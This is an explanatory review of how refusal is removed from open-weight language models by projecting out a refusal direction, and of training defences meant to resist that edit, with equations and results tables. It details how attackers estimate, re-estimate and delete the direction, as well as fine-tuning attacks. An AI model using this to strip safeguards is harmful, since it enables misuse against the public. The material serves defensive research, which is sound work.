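# How far refusal can be hardened in open-weight language models, and whether projection can remove a capability instead

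## What is refusal in an open-weight model, and who can remove it?

A language model refuses when it declines a request instead of answering it. Developers train a chat model in two broad stages, first on a very large body of text, which gives it its knowledge and skills, and then to follow instructions and refuse requests for things like bomb-making advice or malware. Commercial chatbots usually refuse with an apology and a short explanation.

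An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. The model's trained refusals exist only as patterns in the weights, which anyone who has a copy can edit. A developer who worries about this can try refusal hardening, which means changing the model before release so that its refusals are harder to remove. The developer can instead try to remove the dangerous ability itself, so that the model can't provide harmful help even without its refusals.

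### What a release gives away

A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter incoming requests, limit how many a customer sends, watch for misuse and cut people off. None of these protections depends on the model's training. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a J.P. Morgan paper that proposes one hardening method, starts from the fact that an open-weight release gives up all of them. The only safeguards left are those the developer managed to build into the weights.

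Timing also favours the attacker. The developer gets one chance to defend the model, before release, and never sees the requests that attackers will use. Attackers work offline, where the developer cannot suspend their accounts or limit their attempts. The developer can release a better version but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so a technique published two years later works on those copies. A defence must therefore withstand future edits as well as those known on release day.

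*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026), which proposes a different hardening method, also assumes that the attacker knows which defence the developer used. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows how it works. The paper does make one assumption in the defender's favour, that the attacker has no copy of the model from before the hardening. That is reasonable for a new model, but not for one whose original weights are already public, since an attacker can ignore the hardened version and edit the original.

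Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, listed about 600 models with refusal edited out of their weights in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026, according to an NPR story that ran as WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The number of uploads is a poor measure of the number of users, and one popular model can account for many entries, so the tenfold rise mostly shows how easy the edit has become. It is much harder to establish what people do with these models, because they run on private machines where the developer can't see how they are used. NPR had anecdotes about someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model, and about security researchers and police who have legitimate reasons to want a model that never declines.

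### Where refusal sits inside the model

The edit is easy because of how these models store intermediate results. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. This list is the residual stream, the running vector of activations that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Each layer has two parts, an attention step that brings in information from earlier tokens and a small neural network called an MLP, and both work by addition:

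x_next = x + attention(x) + MLP(x + attention(x))

The vector x has 1,536 entries in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,120 in one with 14 billion. Layers add to x rather than overwrite it, so a signal from an early layer stays available to every later layer unless something downstream cancels it.

Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in this space, and there is a simple way to look for one. Take the activations that a set of harmful requests produces and average them, do the same for a set of harmless requests, and subtract:

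d = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless),  r = d / ‖d‖

Subtraction largely cancels what the two sets share, such as grammar or the fact that both consist of requests, and leaves their differences. Dividing d by its length ‖d‖ gives a unit vector r, which estimates the refusal direction. This is a direction in the residual stream along which harmful and harmless requests differ and which helps cause refusal.

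The second half of that definition needed an experiment, since a difference between two averages could easily be a by-product with no effect on what the model does. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they deleted the r component from the residual stream, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests stopped refusing most of them. When they added the component, models refused harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that it could not help because yoga can be dangerous. These results show that refusal needs this component and that adding it is enough to produce a refusal.

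Arditi and colleagues called their paper "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to find the refusal direction. They also left open what the direction represents. It might stand for "harm" or "danger" and lead to refusal only later in the model's computation.

### Deleting one component of a vector

Projection is a linear operation that deletes the part of a vector lying in a chosen direction or subspace. For a single direction r of length one, the matrix that does it is

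P = I − rrᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector alone, and rrᵀ picks out the part along r. Applied to a vector x, this gives Px = x − (r·x)r. The dot product r·x measures how much of r there is in x, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

Three numbers are enough to see it work. Let r = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), which has length one, and let x = (3, 0, 3). Then:

- r·x = 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, so x contains three units of r.
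- The part to remove is 3r = (2, 2, 1).
- The result is Px = (3, 0, 3) − (2, 2, 1) = (1, −2, 2).

Since r·(1, −2, 2) = 2/3 − 4/3 + 2/3 = 0, nothing along r remains, and a second projection would change nothing. If a harmless request had produced the activation (1, −2, 2), projection would leave it unchanged. The two requests would then have the same activation after projection, despite having different ones before, and no later layer could treat them differently on the basis of this vector. Projection still preserves everything perpendicular to r, which in a real model is thousands of dimensions.

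Directional ablation, widely called abliteration, removes refusal by projecting out an estimated refusal direction r. An attacker can apply the projection P to the activations while the model runs, or fold it into the weights so that no layer writes along r. Arditi and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent. Changing the weights produces an ordinary model file that runs at the same speed as the original and needs no special software.

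Removing this component switches refusal off and leaves most of the model's other abilities intact. Arditi and colleagues checked those abilities with standard tests, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K (school-level mathematics word problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions). The table gives the accuracy in per cent before and after the edit for the largest model in each family.

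| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

The scores in the first two columns barely change. TruthfulQA falls every time, and Arditi and colleagues suggest that this is because it covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, where an honest answer looks a lot like a refusal. That is probably only part of the explanation. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for a refusal direction with fewer side effects and cut the TruthfulQA loss by 40% on average. On Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 61.1 to 52.8 with the averaged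 direction and to 56.7 with theirs. So some of the damage comes from a crude estimate of r, and a more careful attacker can reduce it.

### One direction or several?

The strict claim that a single direction carries all refusal has not held up. In a replication in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), deleting one direction cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20%. The remaining refusals must have come from somewhere else.

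Wollschläger and colleagues went looking for the rest. Instead of averaging activations, they used optimisation to search for directions by their effects: adding the direction should produce refusals, and deleting it should remove them without disturbing answers to harmless requests. They found many. In every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families there were cones of up to five dimensions. A cone here is the set of all mixtures

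λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and not all of them zero

where the b's are perpendicular vectors of length one, and where the mixtures, and not just the b's, act as refusal directions. The effect weakens at the edges, since more of the sampled directions did little as the number of dimensions went up. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported larger cones.

Five perpendicular directions might all act on the same mechanism. If r and v are perpendicular, deleting v leaves the r component unchanged at that layer. But later layers are non-linear, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that deleting one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in those layers. They therefore set a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that deleting either direction leave the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed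 for each model, though those found later had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting more of them together removed more of the refusals, as expected if they belong to partly separate mechanisms. But all of these directions were trained toward the same target answers, so the search may have missed mechanisms that are even more distinct.

Models decline requests for reasons other than safety, such as when a question is incomplete, asks for something the model cannot do, or assumes that the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The directions differed considerably, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

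Yet adding any of the 11 directions had a similar effect. On Gemma, each one raised refusals of harmful requests to 92% or more and refusals of harmless requests to 93% or more. The style of refusal varied, from moral disapproval to a reminder that the model is not human. Deleting a direction was more selective. When the safety direction was deleted, safety refusals fell sharply, but the models still declined some 30 to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. Deleting a direction estimated from all 11 sets combined turned 70 to 87% of earlier refusals into answers, depending on the model, so the different kinds of refusal share a substantial common part.

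These findings are reasonably consistent with each other. Refusal depends largely on a low-dimensional component, with one dominant direction and a few weaker ones. Even five dimensions would be only about 0.1% of a 5,120-dimensional space. Deleting several directions takes almost the same algebra as deleting one. If the columns of a matrix R are perpendicular unit vectors, the projector that removes them is I − RRᵀ. The extra directions matter more to the defender, because a model hardened against the loss of one estimated direction may still stop refusing when another is removed. How far this applies to the largest models is unclear, and Joad and colleagues make no claim about models of 70 billion parameters or more.

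### Willingness and capability

Directional ablation changes which requests a model refuses but adds no knowledge. If the original model could not write a working exploit, the edited copy cannot either, although it may now produce plausible code that fails to run. Generative capability is the ability to produce correct, usable content of a given kind, as distinct from the tendency to comply with requests for it or the ability to recognise it in a multiple-choice test.

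Recognising that a request is harmful seems to be separate from refusing it. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), activations at the end of the user's instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful. A few tokens later, at the markers that precede the model's reply, they cluster by whether the model goes on to refuse. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the harmfulness and refusal directions are close in the middle layers and diverge in the late ones, with a similar structure in five model families. A model stripped of refusal may therefore still represent a request as harmful internally and answer it anyway.

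One can also use projection to try to remove a capability instead of refusal. Linear concept erasure, a family of methods for deleting a chosen concept from a model's activations, uses the same algebra. But refusal is unusually easy to remove because it is a yes-or-no behaviour with a compact trigger, which is no reason to expect knowledge of virology, for example, to be stored the same way.

### How researchers keep score

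The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model is judged to have answered after an attack. Muhamed and colleagues give a baseline for an undefended model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which answered 3.8% of harmful requests when asked directly and 85.1% after they projected refusal out.

A person or, more often, another model has to judge whether each attack succeeded, which makes the reported success rates less reliable. The simplest method searches each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". It catches standard refusals but counts gibberish as a success for the attacker, so Arditi and colleagues added a second score from a classifier that looks for harmful content. Success rates also depend on test conditions. In their comparison with other attacks, the rate for the edited Llama-2 7B was either 22.6% or 79.9%, depending on one choice about how the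 test framed each conversation.

Classifiers of harmful content have the opposite weakness, because they score gibberish and evasions as safe. A defence can therefore look excellent because it has broken the model. Brugere and colleagues found that a defended 1-billion-parameter Llama had a near-perfect harm score of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it also refused 86% of harmless requests. They now also measure coherence, the share of replies that are well-formed text, and directness, the share that answer the question asked.

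Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. The usual tests, such as XSTest, collect harmless requests that look harmful, like how to kill a Python process. Some papers report the share refused and others the share answered, so a high number can be bad or good depending on the paper. To test general ability, most papers use MMLU, sometimes with MT-Bench, which grades open-ended conversation. These tests are good at showing that an edit has badly damaged a model, but they are weak evidence about generative capability in a dangerous field, because picking the right option out of four, as MMLU requires, is much easier than writing a procedure that works.

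### Fixed, adaptive and fine-tuning attackers

An attack success rate also depends on whether the attacker adapts to the defense. A fixed attacker applies one known edit, while an adaptive attacker inspects the defended model and fits the attack to it. The most natural way to adapt is re-estimation, which means computing the refusal direction again on the defended model, once or repeatedly. This should work because a model that still refuses harmful requests after a first deletion must have activations that still differ somewhere between harmful and harmless requests. Averaging the activations for each kind of request again will often pick up that difference.

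Adaptive attackers can also choose among attacks, so the average harm in a results table can understate the risk. Brugere and colleagues report both the average harm across several attacks and the maximum. A defence that holds against four attacks and fails against the fifth can have a low average harm, but an attacker who can try all five on their own copy of the model will use the fifth.

Fine-tuning attackers instead train the model further on examples in which it complies. This changes many weights, and the attacker doesn't need to know where refusal is represented in the model. Researchers had shown that fine-tuning removes refusals with little loss of ability before anyone had isolated a refusal direction. Directional ablation mainly reduced the effort required. Arditi and colleagues put its computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under five dollars, with no training and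 no examples of harmful answers.

Brugere and colleagues and Muhamed and colleagues leave fine-tuning out of their tests. Muhamed and colleagues argue that ready-made projection edits account for most tampering with open-weight models. Hugging Face listings support this, since models edited this way outnumber those stripped of refusal by other methods. This is a fair basis for predicting what a casual user will do, but a much weaker one for predicting what a determined attacker will do, because even a modest budget is enough to fine-tune the model.

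## Can refusal be trained to survive the loss of its direction?

Directional ablation works because most of a model's refusals depend on one component of the residual stream. Some defences are designed to keep the model able to refuse even after an attacker finds and deletes this component. To do this, developers briefly fine-tune the finished chat model on a few thousand harmful requests mixed with ordinary ones.

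### Longer refusals

The simplest of these defences changes only the wording of the refusals. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, noticed that chat models begin almost all their refusals with the same few words. They suspected that such short, uniform replies concentrate the refusal signal in the activations, which makes its direction easy to isolate. Longer refusals with more content might spread the signal over more dimensions, so that deleting one would weaken refusal less.

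The extended refusals start with a neutral overview of the topic, then explicitly refuse and give a short ethical reason. For example, the response to a request about faking an email address for phishing explains what spoofing is, declines to help, and adds that phishing is illegal and costs people money. The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write refusals like this for 4,289 harmful requests, and added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers to keep the model useful. Training raises the probability of all these target answers, and the loss has no term for activations or directions.

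Abu Shairah and colleagues tested three small models. They re-estimated the refusal direction on each retrained model and chose the deletion that removed the most refusals while keeping at least 70% of replies coherent. The table gives percentages before and after that deletion.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, original model | Harmful requests refused, extended refusals | MMLU, extended refusals |
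|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100 → 20.7 | 100 → 92.7 | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100 → 90.9 | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100 → 96.7 | 59.6 → 54.4 |

This is a large effect for a change in training data. The training lowered MMLU scores by about one point. Ablation then damaged the retrained models more than the originals, which helps the defender because the attacker ends up with a worse model. The damage also makes the refusal score slightly less reliable, because the judge only labelled replies safe or unsafe and may have counted garbled text as a refusal. On Llama-2, 10.9% of replies were no longer coherent. Even if all of those counted as refusals, the model would still have given a coherent and safe reply to more than 80% of the harmful requests. None of the four main measures covers over-refusal, which is a bigger gap.

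It is less clear why the method works. Abu Shairah and colleagues point to the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, ablation shrank this distance by 38% in the original model but only 13% in the retrained one. After ablation, however, the original Llama-2 had a larger distance than the retrained version (83 against 61) but refused far less. This doesn't refute their explanation, because distances in two differently trained models may not be on the same scale, but distance alone can't explain why the method works. Brugere and colleagues instead describe the method as spreading refusal over more token positions.

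### Training with the direction deleted

A more direct approach is to carry out the attack during training. Adversarial training trains a model on inputs or activations altered in the most damaging way the developer can find. Finding that alteration normally requires a compute-heavy search at every step. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReFAT, a method that deletes the refusal direction instead of running this search.

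The idea came from studying attacks that only rewrite the prompt. Yu and colleagues found that successful attacks shrink the refusal component of the activations, and that restoring it largely stopped them from working. Deleting that component can therefore stand in for many different attacks. They also claim that the deletion approximates the worst possible disturbance, but their evidence is weak because they compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors, and in a space of thousands of dimensions a random vector will rarely have much to do with refusal.

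ReFAT trains on harmful requests x paired with refusals y, and on harmless requests x′ paired with helpful answers y′. It minimises, on average over the examples,

L = −p · log f(y | x, r deleted) − (1 − p) · log f(y | x) − log f(y′ | x′)

where f is the probability that the model gives to an answer. With probability p, the model has to produce the refusal after losing the refusal direction at every layer. The rest of the time it sees the harmful request with its activations intact, so that it also keeps refusing in the normal way. The last term holds ordinary helpfulness steady, with no deletion at all. The refusal direction shifts as the weights change, so ReFAT recomputes it every four steps from a small random sample of requests.

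ReFAT cut the success rate of the attack it simulates from 53.3% to 10.4% on Llama-3 8B, from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral 7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma 7B. MMLU scores changed by less than a point. Training on the same data without deleting the refusal direction left the rate at 50.8% on Llama-3, 70.0% on Mistral and 44.2% on Gemma, so the extra examples of refusal explain little of the gain on the first two models but more on Gemma. Under attack, the defended Llama-3 often opened with a friendly, cooperative phrase and then declined. This suggests that the deletion still suppressed the usual refusal opening but no longer controlled the rest of the reply.

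Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, made the deletion random. Their method, DeepRefusal, estimates one refusal direction before training and keeps it fixed. During training, it replaces an activation h with

h′ = h − Q · M · (r·h) r

where Q is a coin flip for the layer and M another for the token, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. At their preferred setting of p = 0.5, the deletion hits about a quarter of all combinations of layer and token, in a new pattern every time. The model therefore has to be able to rebuild its refusal from whichever places remain. Some training examples also start with the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and have a refusal as the target, which teaches the model to stop partway. Harmless conversations go through the same random deletions, with helpful answers as their targets.

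Xie and colleagues then attacked the defended models with a direction estimated on those same models. Attack success fell from 92.5% to 0.2% on Llama-3 8B and from 78.9% to 0.0% on Gemma 7B, but only from 90.4% to 36.9% on Llama-2 7B. Deleting the original model's direction had given 0.0% success on the defended Llama-2, so its protection depended heavily on which estimate the attacker used. For Mistral 7B, the fourth model, they report only the attack with the original model's direction, where success fell from 94.8% to 0.0%.

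Attack success depended heavily on the amount of deletion. In the same set of runs, it was 73.5% on Llama-3 with p = 0.3 and 3.3% with p = 0.5. More deletion also made the model refuse harmless requests too often. It declined 28.5% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests at p = 0.5, 40.5% at p = 0.7 and 49.5% when the deletion applied everywhere. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within a point of the original on all four models. MT-Bench scores fell by between 0.4 and 0.95, but plain refusal training on the same data lowered them nearly as much on most of the models.

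The two papers disagree about whether recomputing the direction during training works, and the disagreement is unresolved. Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing it, as ReFAT does, and attack success on Llama-3 8B went back up to 75.8%. They found that the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to cause refusal when added or prevent it when deleted. Yu and colleagues got good results from recomputing the direction on the same base model. The papers use different judges and somewhat different versions of the attack, and their figures for the undefended Llama-3 already differ by 39 points, so their figures for the defended models are not directly comparable.

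Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, object that both designs harden the refusal mechanism a model already has. If training deletes only one direction at a time, the model can fall back on another it has already learned and need not build a new one. Their method works in rounds. Each round finds a direction whose deletion disables refusal in the current model, adds it to a list, and trains the model to refuse while a multi-direction projector deletes every direction on the list. On harmless requests, the projector is not applied, and training keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of the original.

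Coalson and Hong report that the resulting models contain several refusal directions that work independently. Across five models, an average of 1.6% of attacks succeeded, and the models still answered 88.5% of benign test prompts. However, all six attacks rewrote the prompt, which can weaken a refusal component but cannot delete it from the weights. The 1.6% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many successive deletions such a model would survive. The last round also leaves a newly learned mechanism that no later round has tested.

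### ART and the most damaging layer

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that directional ablation often defeated TAR and SEAM, two defences built to resist fine-tuning. Their remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), can be used alone or on top of such a defence. It edits the model's weights during training, as an attacker would, and searches for the layer where that edit does the most harm.

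The search is an inner loop:

1. Measure the current model's loss on a batch of harmful answers, c₀. The loss is low when the model gives those answers a high probability.
2. For each layer, estimate a refusal direction from that layer's activations and project it out of that layer's weights, which gives a temporary edited model.
3. Measure the edited model's loss on the same harmful answers, c_ℓ. The difference g_ℓ = c₀ − c_ℓ is the amount by which the edit made harmful answers easier to produce.
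4. Keep the edited model with the largest g_ℓ and discard the others.

The outer loop then trains the real model to do better in that worst case. It minimises

L = −log(c_edited + ε) + 2 · c_safe

where c_edited is the loss of the chosen edited model on harmful answers, ε is a small constant, and c_safe is the unedited model's loss on acceptable text that it should go on producing. The first term rewards the model for finding harmful answers improbable even after the edit. Its logarithm acts as a brake. The gradient of −log c is the gradient of −c divided by c, so training pushes half as hard when the loss is 4 as when it is 2. Without a brake of some kind, training could go on raising the loss on harmful text until it had ruined the model.

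ART computes the gradient of the first term at the edited weights and applies the resulting change to the unedited ones. This is an approximation, because it ignores how changing the weights would move the refusal direction itself. To save compute, Kuo and colleagues searched for the worst layer only every ten steps in a 200-step run. They note that more frequent searches might give better protection.

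ReFAT and DeepRefusal reward a refusal after the refusal direction is deleted, whereas ART only penalises harmful text. A vague or evasive reply therefore satisfies ART's objective as well as a refusal does. This may be related to an example in Brugere and colleagues, where a model trained with ART answered a harmless question about writing a controversial headline by asking what the user meant by "controversial".

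Kuo and colleagues tested ART most fully on Gemma 3 1B. The table shows percentages without and with ART for the attack success rate after ablation, the success rate when the attacker also supplies the first words of a compliant reply, and over-refusal with no attack.

| Model | Ablation | Ablation and supplied opening | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 93 → 49 | 96 → 67 | 0 → 11 |
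| With SEAM | 80 → 64 | 76 → 68 | 3 → 9 |
| With TAR | 76 → 55 | 66 → 56 | 13.5 → 5 |

The fall from 93% to 49% is a real improvement. Nearly half of the requests that ablation used to unlock no longer get a harmful answer, so someone who simply applies a standard edit will have a noticeably less useful model. The scoring also favoured the attacker. Kuo and colleagues made many edited copies of each model and counted a request as answered if any copy answered it, so a single copy would have scored lower.

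But the same model answered none of the harmful requests before the edit, so the edit still disables refusal for about half of them. An attacker working offline can keep all the copies, loses nothing when a request fails, and can reword it or move on to the next one. Supplying the opening words of the answer raises the rate from 49% to 67%. The 49% comes from testing against the kind of edit that ART simulates in training, which is about the most favourable test for ART.

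Adding ART made both SEAM and TAR more resistant to ablation, but the base model with ART alone did better than either combination, ending at 49%. The order was the same on Llama-3.1 8B, where ART alone lowered the rate from 99% to 65%, compared with 78% when combined with SEAM and 67% when combined with TAR. The reason to combine them is that ART alone does nothing to stop fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they tested brings the rate down to that of the unattacked model, and that models will stay exploitable as long as defences suppress compliance but leave the harmful knowledge in place.

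### Rerouting and disturbing activations

Some earlier defences act on the activations that precede harmful output without singling out a refusal direction. Their developers mostly aimed to stop prompt-based attacks. The best known is circuit breakers, from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). Its training method, representation rerouting, takes text in which a harmful answer has already begun and pushes the model's activations away from the original model's. On ordinary text, it keeps them close to the original model's. The trained model then tends to produce gibberish when it starts a harmful answer.

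*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* compares the activations of Llama-3 8B before and after training, using a harmful answer that has already begun. The trained model's activations diverged from the original's, as intended. The activation vectors also often became much longer, though the training was not designed to do this. The material that the training is meant to preserve includes refusals, and leaving them out made the model more robust but less capable.

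This design is attractive for open-weight releases because its protection does not depend on refusal. An attacker could delete the refusal direction and still get gibberish. In tests by Xie and colleagues on Llama-3 8B, circuit breakers cut the success rate of attacks that supply the opening words of an answer from 86.8% to 0.6%. Deleting a refusal direction estimated on the defended model succeeded only 1.2% of the time, but deleting the original model's direction succeeded 48% of the time. A new estimate is therefore not always the stronger attack. Rerouting may have distorted the activations enough to spoil the new estimate while the old direction still controlled refusal. On Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B, attacks using the new estimate succeeded 66.0% and 39.5% of the time, respectively.

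Xie and colleagues also report that circuit breakers reduced Llama-3's GSM8K score from 75.4 to 42.8, which would be a severe side effect. But they report the same MMLU and GSM8K scores, to two decimal places, for Mistral 7B with circuit breakers, and those scores are close to undefended Mistral's. One pair is probably a copying error, more likely Llama-3's.

Muhamed and colleagues class RepBend, a related method, among the defences that reshape the geometry of a model's activations during training. A drawback of all these defences, in their view, is that the training must be repeated for every new model.

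Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs activations instead of rerouting them. It has the same two-level structure as other adversarial training:

minimise over θ: the maximum, over disturbances δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of loss(θ, h + δ)

LAT's inner step searches for a small vector δ that makes an undesirable answer as likely as possible when added to the residual stream. The outer step changes the weights θ so that the model gives the safe answer despite δ, while training on harmless conversations protects its other abilities. The search means LAT needs more compute than ReFAT. Yu and colleagues count 11 forward and 11 backward passes per step for LAT, against an average of 1.5 forward and 1 backward for ReFAT.

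LAT barely helped against directional ablation, although in principle it should cover it, since ablation is one particular disturbance of the residual stream. Yu and colleagues measured a fall in attack success from 53.3% to 45.0% on a publicly released Llama-3 8B trained with LAT, and Xie and colleagues measured a fall from 92.5% to 91.0%. The limit ε is a plausible reason, because LAT prepares a model for small disturbances, whereas ablation removes the whole refusal component at every layer, however large it is. LAT did stop attacks that supply the opening of the response, which had a success rate of 0.0% in Xie and colleagues' tests.

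### A new estimate remains available

Brugere and colleagues point out that ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART all train refusal to survive the deletion of an estimated direction, but leave the activations for harmful and harmless requests separable. An attacker can therefore estimate a new direction on the defended model and delete it. Brugere and colleagues make the same criticism of extended refusal, and the distances that Abu Shairah and colleagues measured support it, since harmful and harmless requests remained well apart in every retrained model.

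Deleting a newly computed direction may not work, because the difference between two averages can reflect topic or tone, and the model may not use that part of its activations to decide whether to refuse. With DeepRefusal on Llama-3 and Gemma, deleting a fresh estimate had almost no effect. On Llama-2, however, the same training left a model against which deleting a fresh estimate worked 36.9% of the time. Brugere and colleagues, who are arguing for a rival method, trained Qwen2.5 7B with ReFAT and found that average harm after ablation was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.80 with no defence. A developer could not have predicted from the training losses which models would keep refusing, because those losses measure refusal only under the deletions made during training.

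## Can the refusal direction be hidden from the attacker?

Directional ablation starts with an estimate of the refusal direction, usually the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Three defences from 2026 are designed to spoil that estimate. Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) adds a large false signal so that the attacker deletes the wrong direction. AMRA replaces the refusal signal with random vectors and adjusts the later layers to respond to them. INSEP trains the model until its activations on harmful and harmless prompts overlap, so there is little difference between the averages.

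### A decoy at right angles to refusal

DDO, the method of Muhamed and colleagues, changes only a few MLP neurons. On harmful requests, these neurons add a large vector to the residual stream along a decoy direction u, perpendicular to the refusal direction r. The difference between the two averages then points mostly along u.

Suppose the averages differ by 2 units along r, and the decoy neurons add 12 units along u on harmful requests only. The difference becomes (2, 12), with the part along r listed first. Dividing it by its length, about 12.2, gives the direction (0.16, 0.99). If the attacker deletes this direction, a signal purely along r loses only 0.16², or about 3%, of its strength.

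The decoy neurons have to respond much more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones, because a vector added to every activation would cancel in the subtraction. DDO gets this selectivity from the way MLP neurons work in Llama and similar models. Each neuron takes two dot products with its input x, passes one of them through a curved function that acts as a gate, and multiplies the two results. The product sets how much of a fixed output vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. DDO sets the weights for the two dot products to r and βr, and the output vector to su, where β and s are positive constants. If a = r·x is the amount of refusal signal in the input, the neuron adds

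δ = s · g(a) · u,  where g(a) = βa² · σ(βa)

and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With β = 1, an input with a = 1 gives g = 0.73 and an input with a = 3 gives g = 8.57, so tripling the refusal signal makes the decoy almost twelve times as large. At a = −3 the gate is nearly closed, and g is only 0.43.

The curve matters because the 3% figure assumed that refusal signal can occur without the decoy. If every unit along r came with six units along u, the two would form one combined direction, and deleting it would remove both. Linear edits have this problem. A linear edit turns every activation x into Mx for a fixed matrix M, so the refusal direction moves from r to Mr, and the difference between the averages moves with it. The attacker can repeat the subtraction to find the new direction. Muhamed and colleagues tried several such edits on Llama-3 8B. Attack success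 was 92% against a linear decoy, 86% against an update that sent harmful activations toward random targets, and 68% against a rotation of the refusal direction.

With DDO's gate, the ratio of decoy to refusal signal varies between requests. Later layers can also add new refusal signal without a decoy. This probably explains why DDO works better when the decoys sit before the layers that refusal depends on. In one test on Qwen3 8B, the attack succeeded 35% of the time with decoys in earlier layers and 80% with decoys among the refusal layers.

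### The four losses

DDO takes over the neurons that contribute least to the residual stream, so that the model loses little when they change. The basic version for Llama-3 8B uses one neuron per layer in layers 6 to 14. Gradient descent then chooses the decoy directions while the rest of the model stays frozen, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. It minimises

L = L_refuse + L_retain + λ · L_confusion + L_first

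where λ is a weight that the developer tunes for each model.

- L_refuse is low when the hardened model gives a high probability to a refusal after a harmful request.
- L_retain measures how far the model's output probabilities on harmless requests have moved from those of the original.
- L_confusion simulates the attack. It estimates the refusal direction on the current hardened model, deletes it, and measures how much the output changes. A good decoy makes this change small.
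- L_first looks only at the first token of the reply to a harmful request. It penalises the model if an agreeing opening scores higher than a refusing one.

Muhamed and colleagues added the last term after some hardened models began by agreeing and then refused mid-sentence. These responses satisfied L_refuse overall, but they are risky because a model that has started to agree may continue.

After each step, DDO makes the decoys perpendicular to r again. One run takes about two minutes on a single data-centre GPU, while the trained defences in the same comparison take 1 to 15 hours. The two minutes exclude the search for good settings, which took 30 runs, or about an hour, for each of the main models. DDO is still fast enough for a site that hosts other people's models to apply it to many of them.

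### How strong the decoy has to be

Muhamed and colleagues also prove a limit on how closely the attacker's estimate can match refusal. Imagine an attacker who collects many differences between harmful and harmless activations as the columns of a matrix C, and then deletes the k directions that account for most of what is in it. The standard attack has k = 1 and a single column, the difference between the averages. The overlap between the deleted directions and the refusal subspace, the set of directions that cause refusal, runs from 0 when they are perpendicular to 1 when they share a direction. It satisfies

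overlap ≤ ρ_R / (σ_k − ρ)

where

- σ_k is the strength of the k-th strongest direction in the decoy's part of C (its k-th singular value),
- ρ is the strength of everything else in C, measured along its strongest direction,
- ρ_R is the strength of the part of that remainder that lies in the refusal subspace.

The result holds only if the decoy directions are perpendicular to each other and to the whole refusal subspace, and if σ_k exceeds ρ.

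Suppose ρ_R = 1, ρ = 2, and the developer can use a total decoy strength of at most 12. The squares of the strengths add, so dividing the total evenly over k directions gives each one a strength of 12/√k.

| Decoy directions, k | Strength of each | Bound on overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 / (12 − 2) = 0.1 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 / (6 − 2) = 0.25 |
| 16 | 3 | 1 / (3 − 2) = 1 |

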